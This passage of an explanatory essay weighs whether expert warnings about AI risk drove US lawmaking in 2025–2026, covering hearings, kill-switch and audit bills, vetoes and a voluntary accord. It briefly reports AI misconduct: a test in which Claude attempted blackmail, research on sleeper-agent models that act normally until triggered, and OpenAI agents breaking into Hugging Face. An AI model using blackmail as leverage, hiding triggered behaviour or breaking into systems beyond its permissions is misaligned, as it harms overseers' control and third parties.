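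Treating such a hearing simply as a result of the warnings would be double counting. The senators invited three people who were already giving warnings, and the hearing gave them another audience.

By June 2025 some members of Congress had shifted from citing eminent people to citing experiments. Most of that month's House hearing, titled "Authoritarians and Algorithms: Why U.S. AI Must Lead", was about competing with China, as thezvi complains in *Congress Asks Better Questions*. But Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked about a test in which Anthropic's model Claude had attempted blackmail, and about research on "sleeper agents", models trained to behave normally until something triggers them. Jack Clark of Anthropic replied that safety testing could help, and Dunn said he wasn't sure he felt a lot better. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, raised the prospect of AI systems doing their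 own research and development.

A year later Moran co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act with Ted Lieu, a California Democrat. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down models that put lives or the economy at risk. A bipartisan group of six House members also proposed compulsory security audits for the most powerful models. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) reports that they did so days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The incident can explain that timing without any famous person's warning. But Moran's earlier questions show that he was already interested in the issue, and Senator Mark Warner had proposed government testing of models before OpenAI's disclosure. Years of warnings may have meant that a few lawmakers had ideas ready when an incident made colleagues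 willing to listen.

The strongest claim that a single warning moved the government concerns Coxon's resignation. According to IAPP, sources told Semafor on September 10, two days after he resigned, that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were working on a safety bill "motivated largely" by his resignation. Support from Thune, the Republican majority leader, would matter a great deal. But the sources were anonymous, and they called the bill the only realistic chance of passing AI safety legislation before the midterms, which suggests they wanted it to succeed. OpenAI had also emailed congressional offices on September 9 urging them to pass a law, and a bill that responds to a young researcher's warning makes a better story than one that responds to a company's lobbying. Coxon's resignation probably helped prompt the bill, but the sources' account is weak evidence that it was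 the main reason.

Lieu responded to the resignation by again calling for kill-switch provisions. He had first proposed them after the break-in, so counting his statement as a separate effect of Coxon's warning would exaggerate the warning's influence.

### Where governments refused or settled for less

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024 despite the experts' support. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to test them for catastrophic dangers and be able to shut them down. Newsom objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security, but he agreed that the state couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting. In 2026 he signed two milder bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, neither of which includes a kill switch, according to IAPP. SB 813 requires the state to designate independent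 organisations by January 2028 to assess the risks of new frontier models. AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors a year later.

The US government has both tightened and loosened its AI policy. In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, which he could do easily because it wasn't a law. Public concern hardly changed in Pew's series over those 15 months and the warnings continued, so the election explains the reversal much better than they do.

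Axios reported that Trump rejected the warnings again in September 2026, saying that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Yet in Politico's poll, 60% of his own voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and 44% favoured a pause. Associated Press' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) also describes worries that cross party lines. This contrast suggests that public fear was not driving federal policy.

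On September 29 the president signed an accord on superintelligence with six technology companies. It covers internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it, according to NDTV Profit. The House members' July bill would have made audits compulsory, with auditors accredited by the Department of Commerce. The accord could still be seen as a sign of government attention, since the president signed it despite calling the danger a "hoax".

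Voluntary arrangements are also hard for outsiders to judge. In August, the White House shared an outline of a separate voluntary security framework with some companies but did not publish the details. More than two dozen advocates from the left and right asked to see them, and the non-profit Protect Democracy sued to have them released.

AI companies have lobbied in more than one direction. In September, OpenAI's Chris Lehane called for mandatory national safety requirements and for global standards "even if that means slowing the advancement of model capabilities". His position is hard to reconcile with the election spending by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, unless the company wants a modest law that it can help write. The details of the Senate bill would show whether lawmakers had responded more to the warnings or to the industry.

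### Why the warnings are hard to credit or dismiss

In a busy year, a measure's timing is weak evidence that a warning prompted it. Suppose (the figures are invented) that lawmakers announce four AI safety measures a month, on random days and regardless of any warning. Each measure has a 23/30 chance of falling outside the seven days after a particular warning. The chance that all four do is (23/30)⁴, or about 35%, so there is a 65% chance that at least one will look like a response to the warning. When new warnings come almost every week, as in September 2026, nearly every measure will fall within seven days after one.

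The break-in at Hugging Face gave people a reason to listen to Coxon's warning, which in turn gave lawmakers a reason to return to the break-in. It may be impossible to say how much each contributed to the Senate bill, because either one alone might not have been enough. The midterm elections on November 3 added another motive. House Democrats were preparing a select committee on AI with subpoena power, but its creation depended on their winning control of the chamber, whatever the warnings had achieved.

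Some comparisons would still narrow down the answer. A pollster who was interviewing people when Coxon resigned could compare those who answered on September 7 with those who answered on September 9, since the two groups would differ in little except the news. Politico's interviews began too late for this, as did most of that month's polls. A poll taken in late August could separate the effect of the break-in from that of the resignation if it repeated a question asked in June and September.

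To study government action, researchers could ask congressional offices for dated drafts of their bills. A clause on loss of control that first appears on September 9 would be much better evidence than a senator's recollection, while one already there in June would rule out Coxon as the cause. Researchers could also count how often members of Congress mentioned extinction, and separately Hugging Face, in hearings before and after each event.

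Comparing states could help measure the influence of elections. New Jersey and Virginia elect their legislatures in odd-numbered years, so their legislators heard the same national warnings in September 2026 without facing voters that November. If they proposed as many AI safety bills for 2027 as legislators in similar states that held legislative elections that year, the midterms would be a less convincing explanation for the sudden interest.
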